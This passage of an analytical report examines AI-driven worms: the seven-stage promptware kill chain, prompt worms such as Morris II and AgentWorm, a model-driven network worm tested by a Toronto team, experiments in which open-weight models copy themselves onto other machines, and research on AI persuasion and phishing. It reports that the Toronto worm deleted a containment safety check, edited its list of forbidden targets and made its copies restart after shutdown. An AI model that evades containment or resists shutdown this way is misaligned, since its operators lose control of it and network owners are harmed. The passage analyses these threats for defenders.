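Schneier himself now thinks that the term "prompt injection" hides too much. With Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman and Ben Nassi, one of the designers of Morris II, he wrote *The Promptware Kill Chain*, which proposes the name "promptware" for malware that takes the form of a prompt. They describe seven stages:

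1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's input. They reserve the term "prompt injection" for this stage.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something that its training or its developer's instructions forbid, which people usually call jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the model looks for files, tools and other agents that the attack could use.
4. Persistence: the application stores the text somewhere the model will read it again.
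5. Command and control: the model fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the attack does what the attacker wanted, such as stealing data or moving money.

Attackers can skip or combine stages. Morris II used five, leaving out reconnaissance and command and control, and no attack in the survey used more.

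In their survey, Brodt and his co-authors report that attacks have come to involve more stages. In their table, none of the 3 attacks from 2023 covered four or more stages, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. This trend is suggestive, but the sample is small, and they chose which incidents were prominent enough to include. The sample also mixes researchers' demonstrations with real thefts, so the trend partly reflects what researchers have been trying to build.

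Most promptware is not a worm. Only 11 of the 36 attacks involved any lateral movement, and seven of those spread through the application's permissions, a software supply chain or links between programs, without copying themselves. An argument for giving promptware its own name therefore doesn't justify a separate name for prompt worms.

Skeptics can also object to the promptware account's definition of injection. Under that definition, injection is complete once the text is in the model's input, whether or not the model obeys it. People more often use "prompt injection" to mean that the model reads the planted text and follows it. In that sense, a single planted paragraph could produce all seven stages, and the copying in Morris II was as much a result of injection as the theft was. The claim that injection is only the first stage therefore depends partly on how the term is defined.

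The stages are still useful because they show where a defender can interrupt an attack that has already got in. An organisation that expects some injections to succeed can still delete stored text or block outgoing copies. The survey found plenty of work on the first two stages but only three kinds of defence against lateral movement. Two of these limit what an attack can reach on the same device. The third checks whether a model's output copies its input. It is easy to install, but it needs regular updates and only works after the first assistant is infected. Companies that treat the problem purely as injection could easily overlook this third defence.

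Brodt and his co-authors borrowed the kill chain from conventional computer security, where the defence company Lockheed Martin published one in 2011. Their argument that promptware is more than injection therefore rests largely on its resemblance to conventional malware, which makes it weak evidence of an unprecedented threat. The argument also didn't require Schneier to change his mind, because an attack can grow naturally out of prompt injection and still need defences that an injection filter doesn't provide.

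According to the survey, the root cause is the one the skeptics identify: a failure to separate instructions from input, as in SQL injection. But the survey describes script injection as a closer parallel. In script injection, an attacker's text runs as code inside an application and can use anything the application has access to. One of the best-known worms spread this way.

### Two earlier worms with old causes

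On 4 October 2005, Samy Kamkar released a worm on MySpace, then a popular social network. It used cross-site scripting, a form of script injection in which a website lets one user's text run as code in other people's browsers. Kamkar put a script on his own profile. When another user viewed it, the script sent Kamkar a friend request from that user, added the line "but most of all, samy is my hero" to the user's profile, and copied itself there. The script then ran for anyone who viewed that profile. Within 20 hours, more than a million users had run it. Growing from one user to a million takes about twenty doublings, so the number doubled roughly once an hour on average.

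Samy is a close precedent for Morris II. In both cases, an application stored text and later treated it as instructions, which ran with the victim's permissions. Samy's cause was not new either. People had discussed worms that used cross-site scripting since 2002, when someone found such a flaw in Hotmail. But copying greatly increased the script's reach. Without it, the same script would have affected only people who viewed Kamkar's own profile.

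MySpace fixed the flaw, as it would have done for any serious case of cross-site scripting, and the US Secret Service raided Kamkar. Worms like Samy became known as "XSS worms", a subtype of cross-site scripting, and another one, Yamanner, spread through Yahoo! Mail in June 2006. The basic remedy, which worked on Samy, was still to stop websites from running users' text as code.

SQL Slammer, a worm released on 25 January 2003, exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's SQL Server. In a buffer overflow, a program accepts more input than it has set memory aside for, and the excess can end up running as code. The Morris worm had used the same type of error in 1988. Despite its name, Slammer didn't use SQL injection, but David C counts buffer overflows, cross-site scripting and SQL injection as versions of one mistake, the mishandling of data and instructions. David Litchfield had discovered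 the SQL Server flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the public heard about it, but many organisations hadn't installed the patch when Slammer appeared.

Slammer's speed was new. Moore, Paxson and colleagues calculated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Code Red, a major worm of 2001, had taken about 37 minutes to double. Slammer was so fast because the whole worm fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, and an infected machine could send out copies without waiting for replies. It infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. It carried no destructive payload, but its traffic contributed to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

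Using tools they already had, administrators at many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. The blocking relieved congested networks but did not limit the infection. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) called Slammer a "new breed of worm" and argued that defences would have to detect and respond to such worms automatically, since no person could act in time. They also warned that less common software was now worth attacking. Earlier worms that searched at random had little chance of finding a program installed on 20,000 machines, but a worm as fast as Slammer could infect all of them in under an hour.

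Three of the six researchers had some stake in this conclusion, because they had predicted very fast worms the year before. Bradner (2003) recalled in a column that their prediction had met with some skepticism, and considered the three "more than vindicated". One group of defenders treated Slammer as a known flaw that needed a known patch, and another treated it as a reason to redesign worm defence. Both had a point, because the patch would have protected any machine that had it, but there was no longer time to install it after an outbreak began.

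No prompt worm has shown a jump in speed like Slammer's. In the AgentWorm log, the text took nearly two minutes to go from Alice's message to Bob's. But prompt worms may be harder to block. Moore and colleagues considered Slammer an ideal case for filtering, because its traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that little else needed. If it had used a common service, blocking that service could have done more harm than the worm. A prompt worm spreads through email, chat and shared files, which an office can't easily switch off. A filter would have to recognise the hostile messages by their wording, which attackers can change without limit.

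### Same cause, different consequences

Both precedents support the skeptics' view of the cause, but they also show that a familiar weakness can have much larger consequences when the attack copies itself. Suppose an attacker sends a planted instruction to 100 assistants and 20 follow it. Without copying, the attack ends with 20 victims. If each newly infected assistant infects two more, the next round adds 40 victims and the one after that adds 80, for a total of 140.

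Copying also changes who the attack comes from. Anna can protect herself from strangers' emails by not letting her assistant read them. But if the worm infects her colleague Ben's assistant first, it reaches her in a genuine message from Ben. This also weakens the rule that a model should have only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading, because Anna may well have given Ben's messages more privileges than a stranger's. A single injection could also come from a hijacked account, but a worm gains more trusted senders as it spreads.

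Prompt worms therefore don't exploit a new weakness. Prompt injection may have been one in 2022, if the NCSC is right about how it differs from SQL injection. But Morris II appeared eighteen months later and needed no weakness other than prompt injection.

Self-replicating prompts do spread in a new way, though the difference is smaller than it first appears. The Samy worm had already spread as stored text that used its victims' permissions. With a language model, the text no longer has to be code, and it can still work after another model has reworded it. In principle, that lets it pass between products that have no software in common. The main evidence for this is Zha and Wang's three-hop chain, for which they reported few success rates.

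Existing defences partly fail against self-replicating prompts. Anything that stops the injection also stops the worm, and so does a person who checks each message before it goes out. Injection is hard to prevent whether or not the prompt copies itself. Copying does weaken defences that trust known senders, but it also gives defenders another chance to interrupt the attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an agent with no permission to act should paraphrase outside text before other agents see it, so that an injection can succeed and still not spread. This would probably reduce the spread rather than end it, because Zha and Wang deliberately searched for wording that survives a paraphrase.

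How an organisation uses its agents determines whether it needs a separate plan for prompt worms. After a single injection, staff can disconnect the affected assistant and check what it did. After a worm, they would also have to find copies in mailboxes, memory files and shared documents, and warn everyone who had received one. A company should decide in advance who would do this if its agents exchange messages without approval, but it has much less reason to if they only draft replies for people to read and send.

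## Does a worm that works out its own attacks differ in kind from older malware?

A model-driven worm breaks into ordinary computers whether or not their owners use AI, so it is not simply prompt injection. Skeptics can instead compare it to malware that rewrites itself, which has existed since 1990. Unlike that malware, which changes how it looks, a model-driven worm changes how it breaks in, so it defeats different defences.

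### Malware that changes its appearance

Early antivirus programs recognised malware by a signature, a string of bytes found in every copy. Virus writers responded by making the copies differ. A polymorphic virus encrypts most of its code with a new key each time it copies itself, and varies the short routine that decrypts it. An early example was 1260, which Mark Washburn wrote in 1990. A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole program into different instructions that have the same effect.

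Antivirus companies learned to run a suspicious program in a simulated computer until it decrypted itself, or to monitor its behavior rather than its appearance. This worked because every copy still behaved the same way. A polymorphic worm that enters through one flaw in Windows uses that flaw however its code changes, so a patched machine is safe from every version.

The Toronto worm does nearly the reverse, varying its attack from one machine to the next while its program stays much the same. No single patch could stop it, but an ordinary signature could probably catch this prototype, because Guan and colleagues deliberately left out polymorphic code and anything else that would make the worm harder to find.

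Having several attacks to choose from isn't new either. The Morris worm had four ways into a computer in 1988, and a modern attacker could start from Metasploit, a toolkit for security testers with a large library of ready-made attacks. Guan and colleagues accept that a worm could carry such a library and try everything in it, but they think it could not interpret ambiguous evidence or build an attack in several stages from what it had just found. These abilities matter most for weaknesses such as a careless file permission or a reused password, which take a different form on every machine, so a worm's author can't store a finished attack for them in advance.

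So a worm that uses a model to work out its attacks differs in kind from older malware only if the model gets it into machines that a long list of prewritten attacks would not.

### How the Toronto worm attacks a machine

The worm surveys the network, picks a machine and records what software is running on it. It tries to gain a foothold, meaning the ability to run commands on that machine, and then looks for a way to get full administrator control. Once it has that control, it copies itself to the machine and starts the copy, which begins its own survey.

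At each step, the worm's program calls the same model several times, each time for a different task. The first call proposes a plan, and the second checks it against a record of failed attempts and removes repeats. The third chooses an action and carries it out, the fourth summarises the result, and the fifth assesses whether the attack is making progress. After several poor assessments in a row, the program makes the model drop its theory about the machine's weakness and try another.

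The researchers used an open-weight model from 2025 without modifying or retraining it. It fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Models of that size make elementary mistakes, such as trying to gain administrator rights on a machine they haven't yet entered, or repeating an attack that has already failed. Guan and colleagues think the models lack information more than reasoning, so they built a program around the model to supply that information. If the worm meets a database error, for instance, the program adds guidance on attacking databases to the model's next prompt. It can also look up known flaws in a reference collection.

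People wrote the worm's guidance, the checks between its stages and its rules for giving up, so a skeptic could fairly say that it still has a fixed repertoire, stored as notes instead of finished attacks. Notes are more flexible, though. The same page on database errors can help the worm attack many websites that the page's writer never saw, provided the model can apply it.

### What it did in the test network

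Guan and colleagues released the worm in a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, which included Linux and Windows servers, workstations, and small devices such as an internet camera. They had planted at least one weakness in each machine. Eleven of the weaknesses came from the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, among them the Windows flaw that WannaCry used. Others were general kinds of mistake, such as default passwords or an unprotected control page. The worm began on one machine with no information about the rest. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each.

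On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. Its longest chains ran to seven generations, and the average was about five.

The paper mistakenly describes the middle figure, 23.1, as 73.8% of the network. That percentage is its share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified. As a share of all 33 machines, it is 70%. The paper's other percentage, 61.8% for machines that received a copy, is based on all 33.

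Single attempts failed more often than these totals suggest. The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts, but its exploits succeeded only 44% of the time. Once it had control of a machine, it copied itself 88% of the time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a complete attack at about 37%. In *Import AI 467* (2026), he considered that high enough to be concerning, yet low enough to make the worm a useful test for future open-weight models.

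The worm made up for its unreliability by trying repeatedly. Several copies could take turns at a difficult machine, each starting its reasoning afresh. If every attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, three attempts would succeed about 75% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some machines are harder to compromise than others, but repetition can still let an unreliable attacker take most of a network if nobody interrupts it.

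In two-thirds of failed exploitation attempts, the model chose a suitable technique but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as misplacing a quotation mark or using a wrong setting. In another quarter, it identified the kind of flaw to look for but couldn't locate it. It did worst with web applications, whose layout it tended to invent, with passwords that it first had to find on another machine, and with Windows systems that it could operate only by typed commands.

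### Evidence that the model adapts

The totals alone don't show that the model did anything a long list of attacks could not. A conventional worm with the right eleven attacks could at least have attempted to break into a third of the machines. Guan and colleagues don't report running such a worm on the same network, which would have been the most direct test of their claim.

There is some indirect evidence that the Toronto worm works out its own attacks. Its exploitation rate, averaged across machines, was 52% for flaws with a published description and often a published attack, and 55% for general weaknesses, where it had no ready-made attack to start from. A worm working from a list of known attacks should do far worse on the general weaknesses. The Toronto worm also did about as well without standard attack toolkits as with them, so it wasn't merely operating someone else's software.

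Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them:

| Recent flaw | Successes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Marimo, a tool for programming notebooks | 13 | 27 |
| Dirty Frag, in the Linux kernel | 15 | 17 |
| Copy Fail, in the Linux kernel | 13 | 23 |

For the two Linux flaws, the model had a document with publicly available attack instructions and adapted them to the machine it was attacking, so these figures don't mean that it discovered anything. Guan and colleagues state that the worm used no zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. The result does show that a worm of this type can take on a new attack without a new version of its program. An older worm's author had to write the attack, add it and release the worm again. Somebody still has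 to supply the instructions, or the worm must be able to fetch them. The researchers supplied them here because the test network had no real internet access.

The best evidence may be a few incidents that nobody planned. One machine's software rejected the network's security certificate, so the worm couldn't download what it needed to copy itself. The model identified the cause from the error message and switched to a connection that needed no certificate, though its instructions didn't mention certificates. In other runs, a safety check misidentified a copy as being outside the laboratory and stopped it from starting, so the parent found the check in the code and deleted it. The worm also edited a list of machines that it was not supposed to attack, but it stayed contained because the barriers that confined it were outside the virtual machines, beyond its reach. In two runs it set its copies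 to restart if someone shut them down, which the researchers had neither requested nor rewarded.

A polymorphic engine varies the code by a rule, whatever the circumstances, while the Toronto worm read an error message and changed what it did next. These examples are anecdotes that the researchers picked because they were striking. But one clear case is enough to show that the ability exists, though not how often the worm would need it.

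### How much the laboratory helped

Every machine in the network was vulnerable and could reach every other, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this and say they were testing how well the worm reasons about a weakness, not whether it can find rare weak machines among well-defended ones or survive while somebody is looking for it. A real office would be harder on both counts, but the experiment didn't measure how much harder.

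The model also had a good deal of help with copying. On its own, it kept making errors when it tried to install the worm's software on an unfamiliar system, so the researchers wrote tools that package the program, install what it needs and launch it. The 88% success rate was achieved with those tools. The model dealt with problems when the tools failed, as with the certificate. The Toronto worm therefore relies largely on conventional software to copy itself, which is the most worm-like part of what it does.

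The main test also differed from the design, in which captured machines run the model. In the 15 main runs, the model ran only on a shared pool of 30 processors that the researchers provided. The pool handled roughly ten requests at a time for each run, which the researchers compare to the capacity of a worm that had already captured a few suitable machines.

A separate test covered installation of the model. The worm received administrator passwords for five machines with graphics processors, and it had to copy itself, set up the model and start a new copy that used it. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, or 68.8%. Copying alone succeeded in 30 of the 32. Both steps evidently work, but the headline averages don't measure a worm that runs entirely on machines it has captured.

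The shared pool of processors may also have affected how fast the worm spread. The number of infected machines grew steadily at first and then slowed, whereas a worm's growth would normally accelerate as new copies start spreading it too. One likely reason is that the copies were competing for the same processors, so adding copies did not add computing power. A real worm's growth might then depend less on how many machines it had infected than on how many of them could run a model. With only 33 machines, it is hard to conclude more.

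The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. Infections by Slammer, an older worm, doubled every 8.5 seconds. Guan and colleagues reasonably expect the gap to narrow as models and processors improve, but the new worms could still be far slower than older ones.

The paper is a preprint still under peer review. For safety, its team has withheld the model's name and much of the design, and is arranging access for vetted researchers. None of them has repeated the experiment yet, so the numbers come from only one group.

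### Worms that bring their own model

A weight-carrying worm has to install its model as it spreads, and several groups have tested parts of that process.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, could make working copies of themselves. The success rates were 50% and 90%, according to notes by the blogger bernardogv on the paper, *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*. The group later tested 32 models and found that 11 could do it, including models with as few as 14 billion parameters. (The number of parameters, or weights, is the usual measure of a model's size.) The Fudan team said this crossed a red line, since many statements on AI safety list self-replication among the abilities that developers should never allow. But the models didn't break into anything. They were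 given a computer and had to find their own files, copy them and start the copy, which is ordinary work for a model that can operate a command line.

Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested agents that also had to break into the target machine. They had to find a flaw in a web application, extract passwords, and set up a running model on the machine behind it, along with a copy of their own program and instructions. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B reached 33% on a single graphics processor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%, but both installed Qwen's weights because their own aren't available outside the companies. A successful copy could then attack the next machine.

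The security specialists in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that this posed an immediate danger, mainly because the most capable models are hundreds of gigabytes in size and anyone monitoring a company's network should notice a transfer that large. One of them, Watkins, said it was not currently feasible for something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself in this way. He is surely right about Mythos. The objection is weaker for a model that fits on one processor, and weaker still for the Toronto design, in which most infected machines never receive the model.

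### Anthropic's television boxes

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, published a report on whether such worms, which it calls "weight-based replicators", could run on cheap household devices. The team tested different parts of the problem in separate experiments, which news coverage has tended to treat as one.

To test whether the devices could run a model at all, the team bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each, connected them and split a model called Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that speed, a 300-token reply, about one long paragraph, takes nearly 13 minutes.

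Another question was whether a small model could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, did so on eight of nine types, from hobbyists' boards to Apple computers and data-centre processors. The Toronto team mostly relied on its tools for this kind of adaptation. Older worms generally work only on the systems they were written for, which for the Morris worm were two makes of computer.

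The spreading experiment used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud. The team put an agent on one of them and left a debugging connection open without a password on the others, so there was very little to hack. The agent had to find a new device, transfer the files, start a model there and repeat the process. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The other open-weight models the team tried could not complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed them. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also complete it, in tests that left out some security steps.

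GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so it could not fit on the devices it was infecting. It ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Tom's Hardware points out that the large model was directing the spread from outside the network. A weight-carrying worm in the full sense must produce copies that can do what their parent did. The Llama copies couldn't, and switching off the server would have stopped the spread.

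The models that can manage the whole process are therefore too big for the devices. Anthropic expects this to change soon. It projects that a model with about 30 billion parameters will be capable enough by the end of 2026, based on past improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure that combines many benchmarks. The projection assumes that general ability is a good guide to performance on this task. Palisade's 33% for a model of 27 billion parameters gives the date some support, although that model ran on a powerful data-centre processor, which a $55 box lacks.

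Even a capable enough model would be slow. Anthropic estimates that a small model running at the speed of the television boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new host, and that the larger Gemma model would need 71 to 150. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of work at the fastest rate, but this figure adds up the work of all the copies, which would run at the same time. If each copy produced one more every 28 hours, reaching two million would take 21 doublings, or about 25 days. This assumes no failures, no clean-up and no need to capture several boxes for each model. The true time could be many times longer and still be well under a lifetime. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic as giving a "doubling time of days".

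Kimwolf, a real network of two million hijacked devices, consisted mostly of such television boxes. Anthropic calculates that a network that large could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, but their combined output would equal that of only about 40 H100s, the data-centre processors that AI companies buy by the thousand. An attacker who wanted computing power would do better to rent it. The boxes are attractive because they are badly defended and nobody can cut them all off at once.

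In one of Anthropic's tests, copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, and their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. Copies of an older worm start with what its author gave them and perhaps a list of stolen passwords. A worm whose later copies spread better than its first ones would differ substantially from older malware, because defenders usually expect an outbreak to be worst at the start, before they have studied it. But this is a single result under easy conditions, and the 84% rate may reflect how simple the task was.

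### A new threat, or an old one with better tools?

Bruce Schneier reacted to Anthropic's report much as he first reacted to Morris II. "It's not a new risk with AI," he told Scripps News, noting that criminals already hijack refrigerators and other appliances to mine Bitcoin or steal passwords. He thinks the problem is that manufacturers make these devices cheaply and often provide no way to repair them. But he thinks AI can carry out the same attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale".

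The experiments support the first part of Schneier's remark better than the second. The Toronto worm used only familiar ways in, and Anthropic's agent used an entry point that had been left open. But neither worm was fast. Tom's Hardware notes that conventional malware can do its work within seconds if its assumptions about the target hold, while a worm with a model may need days for each new host. Schneier's remark makes more sense if the comparison is with a human intruder. A skilled team that studies each machine and designs an attack for it also takes days, charges for its time and can't work in twenty places at once.

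That comparison is the basis of the Toronto team's case for calling the threat new. Nicolas Papernot, who started the project, and his co-authors argue that attackers used to have to choose between tailoring an attack to a valuable target at great expense and releasing a worm that spread almost for free but worked only on machines vulnerable to its few attacks. A model-driven worm offers tailored attacks at close to the cost of an ordinary worm. The often-repeated point that each new victim costs the attacker nothing was already nearly true of WannaCry. The new part would be tailoring the attack to each victim for free, which would give attackers a reason to target machines that were never worth an expert's time.

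David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the study was a "wake-up call". He is not fully independent, since he works at the same university and gave feedback on the paper. Anthropic is more tentative about its own findings and compares AI worms to the coding agents of 2024, which showed little more than "signs of life".

Some of this dispute arises because people have different defences in mind. WannaCry depended on one flaw, so a single patch, installed widely enough, could end the outbreak. No such patch exists for the Toronto worm. Yet most of its targets had only one or a few planted weaknesses, and fixing those on any given machine would very probably have kept the worm out of it. Keeping each machine up to date and properly configured therefore still works as a defence. A company that already does this has reason to do it faster. Few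 companies keep their systems in that state, and one that has relied on being too obscure for anyone to study has lost an important protection.

Opinions also differ on whether anyone could turn such a worm off. Anthropic warns that a worm spread over thousands of household devices would have no central point to shut down. Schneier rejects the idea that a runaway AI can't be stopped, because it runs on equipment that needs electricity: "Turn the power off and it goes away." He is plainly right about any one device, but switching off two million boxes in as many living rooms would mean persuading their owners, most of whom would have no idea that their television was involved. Networks of hijacked devices have posed the same problem for years without using AI.

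On the evidence so far, a model-driven worm differs in kind from polymorphic malware because it responds to what it finds. It is still a poor worm, slower than those of twenty years ago and dependent on weak defences. These two judgements are compatible, and separating them resolves much of the disagreement between Schneier and the Toronto team. The judgement about poor performance is much more likely to go out of date, since two-thirds of the Toronto worm's failed exploitation attempts were execution errors of a kind that better models make less often.

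### Do prompt worms adapt as well?

Guan and colleagues claim only that worms like their own adapt to their targets, though people who say AI worms adapt often mean all of them. Morris II doesn't support the broader claim, because it needed each assistant to reproduce its instructions, not to improve on them.

AgentWorm is a less simple case because only its persuasion adapted. When it spread by direct message, the infected agent answered the next agent's questions and gave reasons that nobody had written beforehand. In doing so, it adapted to its target in the same sense as the Toronto worm. But the conversation was meant to get a particular block of text into the other agent's startup file. That text drifted without adapting to the target, and the worm did worse when the text changed.

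Drift is change that takes no account of the target. A command may soften into a suggestion as it passes between agents because models paraphrase, not because the next agent responds better to suggestions. Over a very large outbreak, drift might produce a more effective worm, since versions that happened to copy well would become more common, as with mutation and selection in living things. AgentWorm's chains of five hops were too short to show this, and the changes that did occur made the worm less effective. Anthropic's copies improved from one generation to the next because they kept notes on what had worked, and AgentWorm had no equivalent.

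Zha and Wang, and later OpenAI, used models to search for wording that works. But they searched before the text reached any victim, so the result was still a fixed text, though a better one. In that respect it resembles an older worm that its author tested thoroughly before release.

A prompt worm made only of text could lose its instruction to copy itself whenever it rewrote its instructions for a new reader, because the model is free to reword that instruction too. The Toronto worm avoids this problem by keeping its program in files, which a computer copies exactly, and letting the model improvise only the attack. AgentWorm's web links and add-ons also avoided it by leaving only the recommendation to the agent, but the stored copy they pointed to gave defenders something fixed to look for and take down.

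## Is persuading people to spread a worm anything more than social engineering?

Worms have depended on persuasion for decades, so an AI worm isn't new just because people help to spread it. A language model could, however, cheaply write to each person individually and answer their doubts. Experiments support parts of that claim, but they mostly measure whether someone complies once, and a worm needs people to pass it on.

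### Worms that people opened and letters that they copied

On 4 May 2000, email users began to receive a message with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" and an attachment that looked like a love letter. The attachment was a program, but Windows hid the file extension that would have shown this. When someone opened it, the program overwrote files on the computer and sent the same message to everyone in that person's address book. It also tried to download a second program that stole passwords for dial-up internet access. ILOVEYOU infected tens of millions of Windows computers.

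The worm needed only one decision from each victim. It then sent itself to other people, who saw a message from somebody they knew. Melissa, a similar attack in 1999, sent itself to the first 50 people in each victim's address book, so it could keep growing if more than one recipient in 50 opened it on a vulnerable computer. A worm that sends itself to so many people doesn't need a good lure. Most people who received the Mydoom worm in 2004 ignored it as spam, yet it infected at least 500,000 computers.

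A chain letter spreads through its readers rather than a program. It includes a request to copy it to others, often with a promise of luck or a threat of misfortune, and it dies out unless enough readers comply. Email made the copying easier. From 1994, people forwarded a warning about a nonexistent email virus called "Good Times" to everyone they knew, following the instructions in the warning.

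Skeptics can fairly cite these cases as proof that attackers have long exploited trust and spread worms through forwarded messages. ILOVEYOU also shows how much more a worm can spread when one person's mistake triggers automatic copying.

### What a model could add

ILOVEYOU sent every recipient the same love letter. Sircam, an email worm from 2001, varied its messages crudely. It attached a file from the victim's computer and had several covering lines to choose from, but because of a programming error, nearly every copy used the same one.

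Suppose Ben receives a strange attachment from Anna's address. In 2000, he could write back to ask whether she had meant to send it, and she would tell him she hadn't. A model that controls Anna's account could read their past emails, write a message that fits them, and answer Ben's question before Anna sees it.

A human fraudster could do the same, but only with a few victims at a time. ILOVEYOU reached millions of people at almost no cost per target, but it couldn't reply to them. A model might give each person the individual attention a fraudster would, while keeping the cost per target low. The Toronto team similarly argues that its worm combines tailored break-ins with cheap copying.

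### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence on persuasion in conversation comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared leading AI models with several groups of human persuaders in a series of experiments with almost 19,000 text chats. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

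Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale of 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat about something else.

| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
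| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000. Before the second round, they spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. Even so, their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

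The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could say. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones.

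The experiments therefore show that a model can persuade people in conversation, but they give weaker evidence that it does so by tailoring its argument to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open the possibility that a longer list of claims is more likely to include one that suits the reader. An attacker posing as Anna would also struggle to exploit length and speed, since they would have to write about as briefly and slowly as she does. Under that restriction, the AI was only as persuasive as a coached elite debater, though that is still much more persuasive than anyone most criminals could hire.

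In a further experiment, which measured action, eighteen professional canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a typical ten-minute conversation cost about £23. A model can hold many such conversations at once, and its cost advantage over human persuaders should be greatest when it does.

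Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating after roughly four and a half months.

### What studies of phishing measure

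Phishing is closer to what a worm's author would want from a model, but it is hard to test realistically. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examines emails that a model bases on a person's public social media posts. According to the paper, trying these emails on the people they targeted would raise serious ethical problems, so its user study instead asked participants how suspicious the emails looked. One group saw three AI-written phishing emails, and another saw three real ones. Both groups also saw two harmless emails.

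This design can show whether a model writes more convincing emails than the criminals it is compared with. But a person who rates an email as credible in a survey risks nothing, and might still hesitate to click on it at work.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) went further and tested AI-written phishing emails on volunteers. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about email, and they received several messages within a few days. The researchers think this made them more cautious than usual and led the study to underestimate the danger. The study could also overestimate it, because volunteers may have expected unfamiliar messages and assumed they were harmless.

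### Why persuading one person doesn't make a worm

No participant in these studies was asked to recruit anyone else. If a worm relies on people to forward it, its reproduction number depends on what share of readers believe the message, what share of believers pass it on, and how many new readers each of them reaches.

Suppose 10% of readers believe a message, 20% of those believers forward it, and each forwards it to ten people. Each reader then leads to an average of 0.2 new readers (0.1 × 0.2 × 10), and the message soon dies out. If a model tripled the share of readers who believe it, the average would rise only to 0.6. If it also tripled the share of believers who forward it, the average would be 1.8 and the message would spread. Better persuasion could therefore make a failed chain letter spread without any new mechanism, but in this example it would have to raise both shares.

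Success at persuading people to give away part of a £1 bonus may not carry over to persuading them to forward a message. The bonus is a small sum, while someone who forwards a message vouches for it to people they know. The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would last long enough for a person to forward an email that afternoon, but may not last long enough for a worm that needs somebody's help for months. The researchers list as an open question whether repeated conversations would keep renewing the effects.

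Friends may also be more persuasive than any model. The persuaders in the experiments were all strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead may not hold against persuaders the audience already trusts. The ILOVEYOU worm benefited from that trust with a three-word message. A worm that got a person to forward it willingly would benefit too, and the sender could sincerely answer a friend's questions about it.

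### The maintainer who refused the code

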